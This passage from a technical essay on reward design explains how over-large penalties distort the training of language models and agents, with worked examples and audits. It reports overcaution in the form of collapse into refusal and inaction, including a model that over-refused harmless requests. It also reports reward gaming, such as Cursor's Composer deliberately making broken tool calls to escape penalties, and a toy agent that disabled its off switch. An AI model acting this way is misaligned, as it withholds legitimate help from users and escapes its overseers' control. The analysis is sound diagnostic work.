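where σ is the function used in DPO's loss. The gap between two scores is therefore the log-odds that people prefer one reply, which measures how much they agree and not how much better the reply is. If 99% of people prefer a reply without a spelling mistake, the gap is ln 99, or about 4.6. If a dangerous error in medical advice is so subtle that only 80% prefer the correct version, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.4. The reward model then penalises the spelling mistake more than three times as heavily as the medical error. When people agree unanimously, the data set no upper limit on the gap, so its size depends on details such as how long training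 lasted.

A designer can check the scale against graded severity labels and correct it in six steps.

1. Define the severity levels and give examples of each. OpenAI's four levels are a reasonable start because they take account of both severity and likelihood.
2. Collect sound replies and make copies that each contain one fault. Have several people grade every fault without seeing the reward model's scores.
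3. Score each pair with the reward model and find the median gap for each level.
4. Choose a penalty for each level, based on the harm or on the risk at which the model should stop.
5. Fit a rising curve that converts gaps into these penalties.
6. Test the curve on new pairs from each subject, including harmless look-alikes, which should receive almost no penalty.

Suppose the median gaps and chosen penalties are as follows.

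| Severity | Median gap | Chosen penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Low | 1.5 | 1 |
| Moderate | 2.5 | 5 |
| High | 3.0 | 25 |

A curve through the points works for the last three levels and would convert a gap of 2.0 to a penalty of 3. But negligible faults also have a gap of 2.0, so the curve would give them a penalty 30 times too large. A rising curve cannot correct two levels that are in the wrong order. The designer would need to use a separate model that predicts severity, or retrain the reward model so that more serious faults must have wider gaps.

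Using the curve in training also requires a sound reply to the same prompt, so that there is something to measure the gap against. The designer should repeat the check as training proceeds, because the policy may start to produce faults that the original pairs didn't include. Group normalisation can undo much of the calibration if it divides by the standard deviation. Yuan and colleagues' result is the nearest experimental support, but they scored safety directly and didn't try to recover it from preferences.

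### Steep penalties for irreversible harm

A steep penalty is easiest to justify when the harm can't be undone. A user whose harmless question is refused can rephrase it or look elsewhere, but a released pathogen can't be recalled. In the example of 1,000 requests, raising the penalty from 99 to 999 prevents two harmful answers and loses 898 harmless ones. That is worthwhile if each harmful answer does more damage than 449 harmless ones do good. Help with a minor scam probably doesn't meet that standard, while real help with a biological weapon easily could. The refusal also has to prevent the harm, which it may not do if the user can quickly find the same information online.

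In the table, raising the penalty from 9 to 99 changes nothing, because the model already refuses every group it can identify as dangerous. An even larger penalty can prevent more harm only by making the model refuse groups that are almost entirely harmless.

Something similar may have happened with Claude Opus 4.7. Weidener and colleagues found that its J was 65% lower than in earlier versions. It was no better at detecting high-risk requests, so the drop came from refusing more harmless ones. This isn't a direct test of steep penalties, because the training rewards are not public. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which suggests a fixed response somewhere in the service rather than a judgement about each request.

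Yuan and colleagues' controlled comparison is more direct evidence. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, where the worst outcomes are irreversible, the model trained to refuse was not measurably safer than the one trained with the graded reward. The graded-reward model's safe replies also scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. But 620 prompts are too few to detect a difference in very rare failures, which are the ones a steep penalty is meant to prevent.

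A steep penalty is easiest to defend when it applies to a narrow, well-defined output, such as working instructions for a weapon, rather than to a whole subject. Lesser faults in the same subject should keep their small penalties, or marginal deterrence disappears again. A developer can also enforce the strict rule with a separate filter, as Anthropic does with the classifier in front of Opus 5, but a filter can over-refuse too, as shown by the 517 blocked prompts with harmless labels.

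## Tying the penalty to the aim

Even a penalty that measures a behaviour perfectly can do harm if the behaviour doesn't matter or matters only as a sign of something else. Suppose a company trains a telephone agent to settle billing disputes and deducts 0.5 for every call longer than ten minutes. Call length is measured accurately, but a long call only sometimes means the agent is confused, and an agent that hangs up sooner may be just as confused.

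Before using a penalty, a designer can ask how often, if ever, a competent performer who fully served the aim would incur it. Suppose each call over ten minutes incurs a penalty of 0.5, and a skilled agent runs over on 2% of routine calls and 60% of complicated ones. If one call in five is complicated, the agent runs over on 13.6% of all calls. The average deduction is only 0.068 across all calls, but 0.3 on complicated ones. If patient work on a complicated call earns 0.7 before the penalty, it earns an average of 0.4 after it. Training will then favour passing the caller to a colleague if that earns 0.45.

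The designer should therefore apply the test to each type of task separately, ideally using records of good human work. A rule against calling outside business hours passes for every type, because a skilled agent never needs to break it. Penalising what an overseer notices can also teach a system to hide its conduct instead of improving it.

### Penalising actions that a program can check

Most of the penalties that Li and Shi propose in *RLVP* pass this test. A program compares each action with the state of the environment just before it. If the agent breaks a rule, for example by acting on an account before checking the caller's identity, the penalty applies only to the words of that action. An action that meets a requirement earns a credit. The whole attempt still earns a reward if it succeeds.

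Group normalisation learns only from differences between attempts, so the effect of the rules depends on how much they add to those differences. With O for the outcome, Φ for the score from the rules and w for its weight, the variance of the total reward within a group is

$$\text{Var}(O) + w^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2w\,\text{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and one success and one failure each break a rule and receive a Φ of −1. At w = 0.2, the outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance and the rules contribute 0.01, or about 4% of the total. If all four attempts fail, all of the variance comes from the rules. Li and Shi normalise the two signals separately before combining them, so that the outcome doesn't overwhelm the rules.

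On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on outcomes broke a rule in nearly every episode. Adding the penalties and credits eliminated violations in almost every episode without lowering the success rate. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of real command-line tasks, the penalty cut violations from 3.71 per episode to 0.66, while the success rate stayed low and about the same. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B five times with the penalty and five times without it, and every run with the penalty had fewer violations than any run without it. Agents trained with the penalty committed about one violation for every 20 productive actions, compared with nearly one for every productive action without it.

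A competent administrator would almost never drop a live database, so penalising that command is safe. But some tasks require deleting a directory, so a rule that penalised deletion regardless of the task would penalise good work.

### Four design rules and their evidence

Li and Shi draw four rules from their experiments.

1. Penalise a specific bad action, never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid all unproductive steps by taking no steps.
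2. Keep the success reward as the main driver, because an agent can avoid any penalty by doing nothing.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, so that the agent learns what to do instead.
4. Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the compliant action during training, and that it can't earn the credit in some easier way.

The evidence for the success reward is the collapse into inaction described earlier, which happened in theorem proving, not on TerminalBench. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs are checked step by step by a program, and penalised each step that produced an error. Even with an added credit for progress, two of three runs collapsed. This penalty also fails the competent-performer test, since good mathematicians often try steps that don't work. The experiment therefore can't separate the harm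 of a missing success reward from the harm of punishing trial and error, but the argument for the rule doesn't depend on this experiment.

To test the credits, Li and Shi compared versions of the method on new tasks over five runs. Without the credits and a few scripted demonstrations, penalties did not reliably produce agents that both succeeded and followed the rules, while the full method did. They also phased out the penalties and credits once agents complied. In related experiments, leaving them in place led agents to take unnecessary steps to comply.

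The demonstrations matter most when an agent would never find the compliant action on its own. In one task, writing to a protected file failed silently unless the agent had first read an access file and requested permission. Every method that relied on rewards alone scored zero, while one scripted demonstration was enough for perfect success on new versions of the task.

Li and Shi also used the model to detect its own violations. It caught every one, but about 6% of the violations it flagged were false positives. Agents trained on its judgements averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task, compared with 0.38 violations and a success rate of 0.33 for agents trained with the fixed rules. Li and Shi attribute the worse results to the false positives. But the success rate of 0.33 is a mean over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one perfect run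 and two complete failures would produce, so the advantage in success may come from a single run.

A rule can pass the competent-performer test and still fail in training. On τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, Li and Shi used general rules such as confirming before making a change. A competent agent could follow these on every call, but the trained agent learned to stop making changes, which was easier, and it collapsed within a few iterations. Rules closer to the task, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, avoided the collapse but did no better on average than rewarding the outcome alone. The hard part was working out what the customer wanted, and no simple rule could check that. A designer should therefore also ask whether following the rule while doing the job is easier than avoiding the job.

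Better conduct doesn't guarantee better results. On real software repairs, a model with 8 billion parameters learned from the rules to run more tests and make fewer untested edits, but it fixed essentially no bugs with or without the rules. The model earned credits for running tests, so some of its improvement in conduct came directly from that reward.

Li and Shi acknowledge that their strongest result comes from tasks the model almost never completes, that people wrote the rules by hand, and that they haven't tested the method on live calls. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an assistant for phone calls and customer service, and Shi is at the University of Washington. They directed the project by voice while a coding agent planned and ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Independent replication would therefore be especially valuable.

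### When reasoning is worth its length

Designers penalise length because reasoning models often write far more than a question needs. But a competent model also writes at length when a question is hard, so a length penalty can easily cut reasoning that the answer depends on.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measured how accuracy varies with answer length on two sets of mathematics problems, using three sizes of Qwen3. Length mattered little on easy questions, which the model nearly always got right, or on hard ones, which it rarely got right. On questions it got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy peaked near the typical length of a correct answer and was lower for shorter and longer answers.

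One simple penalty starts with a reward of 1 for a right answer and subtracts the length as a share of the maximum. Another deducts only from right answers, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes as a common choice. In the table, the second penalty removes half the reward at the maximum length, a short attempt uses 10% of that length, and a long one uses 60%.

| Question | Attempt | Chance of being right | Reward, length always subtracted | Reward, deduction on right answers only |
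|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Short | 95% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Easy | Long | 96% | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Partly solvable | Short | 30% | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Partly solvable | Long | 60% | 0.00 | 0.42 |

Both penalties rightly favour the short attempt on the easy question. On the partly solvable question, the first penalty also favours the short attempt, because the extra reasoning would have to raise accuracy by 50 percentage points to offset the added penalty. Under the second penalty, it only has to raise accuracy by about 36% of its starting value.

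Even the second form can do harm. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply mixing a length penalty with a correctness reward often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the question. On a difficult question, the shortest right answer in a group may be right by luck, and training then encourages answers that short.

How much reasoning is unnecessary also depends on the model. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model could lose 90% of its reasoning on primary-school mathematics and still answer correctly, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened its answers much less. The paper warns that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs.

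*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a more extreme reward, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that exceeds the maximum length. Suppose careful reasoning is right 50% of the time, wrong 10% and too long 40%. Its average reward is 0.1, which is less than the 0.15 from a quick guess with a 15% chance of being right.

Many remedies make the penalty depend on difficulty or accuracy, as the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalises only answers that come close to the maximum length, and multiplies the penalty on right answers by s^γ, where s is the share of attempts that solve the problem. At γ = 1, a right answer to a problem solved once in ten attempts gets a tenth of the usual penalty. Answers that hit the limit unfinished always get the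 full penalty, so the model can't gain by reasoning indefinitely. The scheme is most lenient on the hardest problems, where *To Think or Not to Think* found that length made little difference. Some of the extra reasoning may therefore be wasted, but that is less harmful than cutting reasoning the model needs.

Reward models can also learn a length penalty that nobody specified. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. One from the Allen Institute for AI scored a concise right answer above a wrong one 81.2% of the time, but scored a padded right answer above the same wrong one only 56.2% of the time. Its developers had chosen training data to remove the usual preference for long answers, and they seem to have overcorrected. Some penalty for padding is reasonable, but it shouldn't cause a wrong answer to score above a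 right one.

### Marking down honest doubt

A competent performer who is unsure says so. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers, all five reward models gave those answers lower scores. When the right answer carried this phrase, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 9.4 to 30.6 percentage points, with an average drop of 22.6.

Some of this preference is sound, since a confident right answer should score above a hesitant one. But when both answers are wrong, the hesitant one should score higher because it misleads the reader less. The table shows how often one of the models, Skywork-Llama-8B, ranked answers correctly on multiple-choice mathematics. Skywork-Llama-8B led a standard ranking of reward models at the time.

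| Correct ranking | Original model | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant right above confident wrong | 26.5% | 68.1% |
| Hesitant wrong above confident wrong | 0.7% | 60.2% |
| Confident right above hesitant right, where the model knew the answer | 100% | 59.9% |

The repair works on the reward model's internal state h, a list of numbers from which it computes the score. Fein and colleagues average the states for hesitant answers, subtract the average for confident ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents hesitation. They then remove the part of each state that lies along it:

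$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The repair cut the loss of accuracy to under 2 points in every model, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. But it also removed much of the justified preference for confident right answers, as the last row of the table shows. A similar repair for stated levels of confidence needed careful tuning. In the Allen Institute model, the correlation between the confidence it preferred and whether the answer was right rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at half strength, then fell to 0.10 at full strength.

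The bias against hedging probably comes from human raters. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that an earlier reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Emphatic statements scored only 0.82, so the reward model was not simply favouring confidence. The human raters in the datasets also disliked hedging and did not particularly favour emphasis. Training on such scores can counteract an abstention reward by penalising the trained model for admitting doubt.

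### Marking down a dialect

Dialect has no bearing on whether an answer is right or safe, so a dialect penalty could lower the score of every reply from a competent model that answers in the user's dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for such a penalty against African American Language. They used a program to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, from mainstream English into African American Language. The models' accuracy at choosing the better reply fell by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

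Some of these errors affected safety. One model preferred the reply that refused when a user asked in mainstream English for a partner's phone PIN, but it preferred the reply that gave a PIN when the same exchange was in African American Language.

The evidence that reward models mark down the dialect itself is mixed. On the translated replies, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher. On pairs of texts written by people, six scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no significant difference. Speakers rated one translation method as only moderately natural, so clumsy translation may partly explain the first result. However, Mire and colleagues scored the human texts without the prompts that reward models normally receive. The models are also old now, so anyone training with a newer one could repeat the check on paired texts written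 by native speakers.

### Penalties that discourage harmless change

An agent told to fetch a box may break a vase on the way. A designer can penalise change in general instead of listing everything the agent must not break, but nearly every useful task changes something. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed how such penalties can make an agent behave worse than it would without them.

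Their penalty compares the current state with a baseline state. One of their measures, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, compared with the baseline. If pushing a box into a corner puts 40 of 100 states out of reach, the penalty is 0.4 times a chosen weight. If pushing it sideways puts 5 out of reach, the penalty is 0.05 times that weight. A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline. Neither push can be undone, so both get the maximum penalty, and the agent has no reason to choose the less damaging one.

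The choice of baseline matters just as much. In one small simulated world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer while the agent walks to a goal. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would permanently change the world. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase is broken in the baseline.

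The table shows scores averaged over 20 runs, with 1 for the intended behaviour and 0 for the unwanted one. The version of relative reachability used here also counts a state as partly lost if it takes longer to reach.

| Baseline for the penalty | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 | High |
| World if the agent had never acted | High | 0 |
| World if the agent had skipped its latest action | High | High |

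Krakovna and colleagues chose the best of eight penalty sizes for each entry, so the zeros don't come from a badly chosen size. Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action avoids both problems, because the agent is penalised for each change once, when it makes it. This baseline can fail too. If a driver who does nothing will crash, spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty, because the spill changes little compared with the crash.

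A designer must also decide whether to penalise the agent only for removing possibilities or also for creating them. When Krakovna and colleagues compared outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and penalised only losses, the agent disabled its off switch. Penalising both prevented this, but they note that it can also hinder improvements that people want. These experiments used tiny worlds and a perfect simulator of what would happen if the agent did nothing. They show that the perverse incentives exist, but not how often they would arise in a large system.

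### A pointless rule that helped

A competent forager would eat a harmless berry, so a penalty for eating one fails the test. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found that such a penalty can still help a group of learning agents.

Eight agents at a time moved around a simulated world and ate berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour were poisonous. A hundred steps after eating one, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry, and this delay made the cause hard to learn. Any agent could punish another, in which case the punisher lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some groups, eating the poisonous berries was taboo. An agent that broke the taboo appeared to the others in a different colour, and any agent that punished it gained 15 points instead of losing 20.

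Groups with this taboo earned more than groups without one, because punishment arrived at once while the poison took effect later. Groups with a second taboo, on a harmless berry, earned more still. Köster and colleagues' explanation is that agents have to learn to comply with each taboo separately, but punishing offenders works the same way for every taboo. The pointless taboo therefore gave agents more practice at enforcement, which made the useful one easier to learn.

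The pointless rule also did harm, because the group lost 20 points overall each time an agent punished another for eating the harmless berry. Saving one later berry from the effect of poison is worth 3 points, so each punishment had to lead to about seven such savings to make up for the loss. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had already argued, with a formal model, that groups with more pointless rules do better if the rules cause no losses.

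The benefit probably doesn't extend to the other penalties in this section, because a program or reward model applies them without needing practice. The benefit could matter when several agents learn to enforce rules on one another, but a designer might give them the same practice by staging more violations of the useful rule, without punishing anything harmless.

Pointless rules may carry another risk because language models can infer rules that nobody set. *NormGym* (2026) tested whether current models could learn a social norm by interacting with others. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 had inferred by the end, 43% were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it, and 41% of those concerned zones or regions. GPT-5.6 Sol inferred fewer rules, but only 34% were even partly correct. A model that generalises this freely could infer several prohibitions from one pointless rule, so anyone who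 trains with such a rule should check what else the model has stopped doing.

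## Detecting and correcting over-penalisation

Over-penalisation is hard to detect from a reward curve, because the curve doesn't show what the model has stopped attempting. A designer can catch many bad penalties before training starts, when fixing one takes an afternoon instead of another training run. The rest show up only in measurements tracked separately from reward during training, and finding their cause takes controlled tests.

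### Audit the penalised outputs

Run the starting model on the training tasks, apply the proposed penalty, and pick 100 of the penalised outputs at random. People who know the task then grade them without seeing why the checker objected. Suppose they judge 12 of the 100 to be good work. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a plausible range for the true share:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

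Here p̂ is the share in the sample, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 12 in 100, the range is 7.0% to 19.8%. With 48 in 400, it narrows to between 9.2% and 15.5%. Even if the graders found no good work among 100 penalised outputs, the true share could be as high as 3%.

This is the share of penalties that are mistaken. The false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that are penalised, so calculating it also requires the number of good outputs. If the checker penalises 400 of 1,000 outputs and everything it accepts is good, about 48 penalties are mistaken and about 648 outputs are good (the 600 accepted plus those 48). The false rejection rate is then 48/648, or about 7.4%, with a range of 4.5% to 11.7%.

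A designer should repeat the audit as the policy improves, because a larger share of the penalties will fall on good work even if the checker gets no worse. With the same checker, a policy that does good work 90% of the time will receive about 67 mistaken penalties and 100 deserved ones per 1,000 outputs, so 40% of its penalties will be mistaken.

The graders should also note what the mistaken penalties have in common. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), a report by Microsoft researchers on a mathematics model that writes and runs code, describes a filter that made training less likely to use correct solutions with repeated phrases. The model's reasoning scores fell. The researchers read the filtered solutions and found that the filter had often flagged pairs of similar tool calls with different inputs, which the model had made to check its result. Reading a few dozen of these solutions before training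 would probably have exposed the problem. The researchers went back to a reward based only on the final answer.

### Score a policy that does nothing

The designer should then score a few scripted policies under the proposed reward, such as stopping at once, refusing every request, always asking a question and always sending a broken tool call. If one of them scores higher than the starting model on some type of task, training may push the model towards it.

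*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service simulation. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to look up the booking and decline. The benchmark mainly checks whether the database ends up in the correct state, so an agent that never looks up the booking also passes. If these checks were used as a reward, an agent that had learned to complete only 30% of the airline tasks would earn more by doing nothing.

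A KL anchor is unlikely to prevent total abstention from scoring better than the starting model. Che and colleagues show that abstention wins whenever the anchor's coefficient β is below the starting model's average loss divided by the KL divergence of total abstention from that model. For the earlier model that answers 88% of the time, the divergence is about 2.1, so if its average reward is −0.2, β would have to exceed about 0.09. They put typical values between 0.001 and 0.05.

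### Log the parts of the reward separately

Total reward can rise while a model becomes less useful. In the example below, a completed task earns 1, a failed attempt loses 2 and declining earns 0. The last column assumes that the actual harm to the user from a failure is only 0.5.

| Training step | Tasks attempted | Tasks completed | Penalty per task | Total reward per task | Value to the user per task |
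|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 60% | 42% | 0.36 | +0.06 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 30% | 25.5% | 0.09 | +0.165 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 20% | 19% | 0.02 | +0.17 | 0.185 |

The reward and the penalty both improve at every check, while the value to the user falls by more than half. A designer who plots only the total would probably let this run continue.

Five measurements reveal over-penalisation: coverage, action rate, refusal rate, penalty per rollout and task success. Action rate is the number of consequential actions per task, such as edits or commands. It can fall while coverage stays level if the model still starts tasks but does little on them. It helps to measure all five on a fixed set of held-out tasks. If coverage is near 60% on 500 tasks, a fall of more than about 6 percentage points between two checks is unlikely to be due to chance.

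Rewards for intermediate steps also need their own training curves. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) trained agents to answer questions about images using search and zoom tools. One run rewarded tool calls only for matching their goal. Late in training, that reward rose while the reward for correct answers collapsed, and the agent's image searches climbed towards four per attempt. In the runs that also scored the information the calls returned, image searches stayed near 0.5 per attempt and the answer reward held steady.

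Every rollout should also be logged under one outcome (completed, failed, refused, answered with a question, cut off, broken or discarded) so that the shares add up to 100%. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a study of agents trained with unreliable tools, provides a good model for such a log. It recorded the true outcomes, the rewards the trainer observed and the resulting advantages for every group of attempts. A designer can use all three to tell whether an error came from the checker or from the normalisation.

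### Two ways around a penalty in Cursor's Composer

Composer, the agent in Cursor's code editor, reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains it on the reactions of real users. Cursor deploys a version of the model, turns billions of tokens of user interaction into rewards, updates the model, runs its standard tests and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours.

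At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so never received a negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

Discarded attempts produce no update, so training probably encouraged the broken call indirectly. Penalties on real attempts at hard tasks would have shifted some probability to the broken call, which was never penalised itself. Cursor doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

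Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of what the company calls a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a change, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

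Penalising rejected edits can encourage a model to ask unnecessary questions. Suppose an edit the user keeps gets a reward of 1, an edit the user rejects gets −1, and a question gets 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept then averages −0.2, so asking scores higher even when the request is clear. One remedy is to give the question the reward of the edit that eventually follows. If the user's reply raises the chance of the edit being kept to 80%, asking averages 0.6. If the reply adds nothing, asking averages the same −0.2 as editing straight away, and a small penalty for taking the user's time makes it the worse choice.

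The model could avoid a penalty in one case because failures carried none, and in the other because the penalty applied only to written code. In both cases, one way of ending a task had no score that reflected its value to the user. Before training, a designer can list every way a task can end, including endings that the data pipeline discards, and check that each has such a score.

This is the company's own account, and it charts the editing rate but omits how many broken calls Composer made, what replaced the faulty reward and whether users were happier afterwards. Jackson and colleagues also argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when users are real rather than simulated. That may be true of bad code, but the two escapes arose with real users, because the reward left out part of what those users wanted.

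Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar monitoring for a later model. During training, the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another point it stopped using any tool but the terminal. Cursor sometimes adds rewards to counter such habits. It also tests for errors in both directions, evaluating how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question. Both tests matter after a fix, because a reward that makes the model less hesitant to edit could easily lead it to make edits nobody requested.

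### When developers discard failures

Other developers disagree about whether to discard failed attempts. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's research agent, reports that training on all failed attempts made learning much less stable and could lead to collapse in long runs. Its developers therefore excluded some of them, such as those that reached the length limit before giving an answer.

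rStar2-Agent reports that overlong attempts became more common when they were left out of training. Many contained repetitive text, and without a penalty nothing discouraged the model from producing it. When the penalty was kept, a sudden rise in overlong attempts reversed within a few steps. In small trials, Cursor saw no benefit from leaving such attempts out, and it kept them in for Composer 2.

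The difference may depend on whether the overlong attempts contain mostly sound reasoning or mostly repetition. A designer can check this by reading a sample of them.

*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) reports a failure that resembles Composer's broken tool calls. After about 40 training steps, small models such as Qwen3-4B often began producing masses of malformed tool calls, which crashed the training. The researchers then ended an attempt at its first malformed call and treated it as a format violation. Nothing suggests that these models were avoiding a penalty, so a rise in broken calls doesn't by itself prove over-penalisation.

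### Force an answer and score it

A model that declines a task may have lost the ability to do it, or training may have made it unwilling to try. To distinguish the two, evaluators can take a fixed set of tasks that the model now declines, remove the option to decline, and score the results. For a coding agent, this could mean preventing it from asking questions and requiring an edit. Evaluators should run the same test on the model from before training, because forcing an answer can itself make answers worse.

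If the two models score about the same, the ability is intact and the penalty has probably suppressed its use. If the trained model does clearly worse, it has lost ability. Penalties may still be the cause, since likelihood displacement can lower the probability of good answers too.

A few attempts per task are not enough to measure a model's accuracy reliably. If the model answers correctly eight times out of eight, we can be 95% confident only that it is right more than 69% of the time. Che and colleagues made 256 forced attempts at each question. With that many attempts, 240 correct answers would put the lower limit at about 91%.

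Accuracy on the questions a model chooses to answer is easier to measure. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with an F1 reward, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. In the runs that collapsed, the overall score fell because the agents answered fewer questions, while their accuracy on the questions they did answer stayed fairly steady. This measure can mislead, though, because a model that has lost ability can maintain its accuracy by answering only the easiest questions.

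An agent can collapse into inaction even without a penalty for errors. This happened to the agents that Xu and colleagues trained, although wrong and missing answers both scored zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents were avoiding the effort of complex reasoning, but the reward didn't penalise effort, so the cause remains unclear.

### Switch off the penalty for one group of prompts

Researchers can find which prompts' penalties cause the damage by starting two runs from the same checkpoint, with the same data order and random seeds, and removing the penalty for one group of prompts in one run. Che and colleagues used this test to show that penalties on hard questions had stopped the model from answering easy ones.

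If behaviour recovers on prompts outside the chosen group, the group's penalties were spreading to them. If it recovers only inside the group, those prompts' own penalties are the cause. If nothing recovers, the cause may be another part of the reward or the training software. For example, a bug that makes attempts come back as empty text while training continues would look the same on a chart as collapse into inaction. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting agent research, cites a report of such a bug in verl, a widely used training library.

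Comparing just one pair of runs can easily be misleading. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) trained Search-R1, a search agent, ten times. One run had collapsed by step 200, seven by step 500 and nine by step 1,000, so a test that stopped at step 200 would miss most collapses. If each run independently has a 70% chance of collapsing by step 500, there is a 42% chance that exactly one run in a pair will collapse, even if the change being tested has no effect. With three pairs, the chance that only the penalised run collapses in every pair is below 1%.

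Comparing runs with different penalties requires a measure that doesn't depend on the penalty. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims, compared two otherwise identical runs. One gave coarse penalties for tool failures, and the other gave graded penalties for malformed calls, repeated errors and similar faults. The graded penalties produced smoother curves for reward, loss and several other quantities. But a graded reward changes less abruptly by design, so the smoother curves are weak evidence that the model checks claims better. Task success on the same held-out claims would be a fairer comparison.

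### Rerun at half and double the penalty

Rerunning with penalties of other sizes shows whether the current one is too large. In the example where a failed attempt loses 2, suppose the model has a 95% chance of success on a fifth of the tasks, 65% on a tenth, 55% on three tenths and 45% on the rest. The table shows the best policy for each penalty.

| Penalty for failure | Break-even chance | Tasks attempted | Tasks completed |
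|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 42% |
| 2 | 67% | 20% | 19% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 19% |

Doubling the penalty has no effect here, because the model already declines every task it could reasonably doubt. Halving the penalty more than doubles the number of completed tasks. A designer who tried only the larger value would wrongly conclude that the size of the penalty doesn't matter.

If halving the penalty raises success without increasing serious faults, the original penalty was too large. If serious faults rise sharply and success stays level, the original penalty was strict but useful. If success falls as the penalty grows while the faults continue, the penalty is probably aimed at the wrong behaviour, and changing its size won't help.

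If neither halving nor doubling the penalty makes any difference, group normalisation may be cancelling the penalty's size. The designer can check this before rerunning training by halving and doubling the penalties in the logged rewards and recomputing the advantages, which takes minutes. If the advantages barely change, the reruns will not be informative.

### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely fault | First remedy |
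|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, coverage falls, forced answers are still good | Declining pays better than a reasonable attempt | Charge for needless inaction |
| Coverage falls even on tasks the model nearly always gets right | Penalties on other prompts are spreading | Separate the penalised prompts or balance the mix |
| More broken, cut-off or discarded attempts | Some failures escape the penalty | Score them as failures |
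| More questions about clear requests | Only finished work can lose reward | Give the question the reward of what follows it |
| A step reward rises while task success falls | The model earns the step reward without doing the task | Remove the step reward or tie it to the result |
| Success falls as the penalty grows, but faults continue | The penalty targets the wrong behaviour | Audit the penalised outputs and narrow the target |
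| Half and double the penalty give the same result | Normalisation cancels its size, or it isn't the cause | Recompute the advantages |
| The model works out one answer and gives another | A wrong label in the training data | Correct the label |
| Forced answers get worse too | Lost ability, perhaps through displacement | Return to an earlier checkpoint and limit the negative updates |
| Attempts suddenly come back empty | A software fault | Run the same checkpoint outside the training system |

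These are starting points, since several faults can produce the same symptom. Harder tasks, for instance, can also lead to more cut-off attempts.

### The order of repairs

Correcting over-penalisation starts with checking the labels, because every other repair assumes they are right. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a geometry problem whose answer was 24 but whose training label gave a higher reward for 48. The model repeatedly derived 24 in its reasoning but kept writing 48, which it finally submitted. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that the model had memorised the wrong answer. The company often saw this wavering on problems with wrong labels, so searching training transcripts for it may be an easy way to find more of them.

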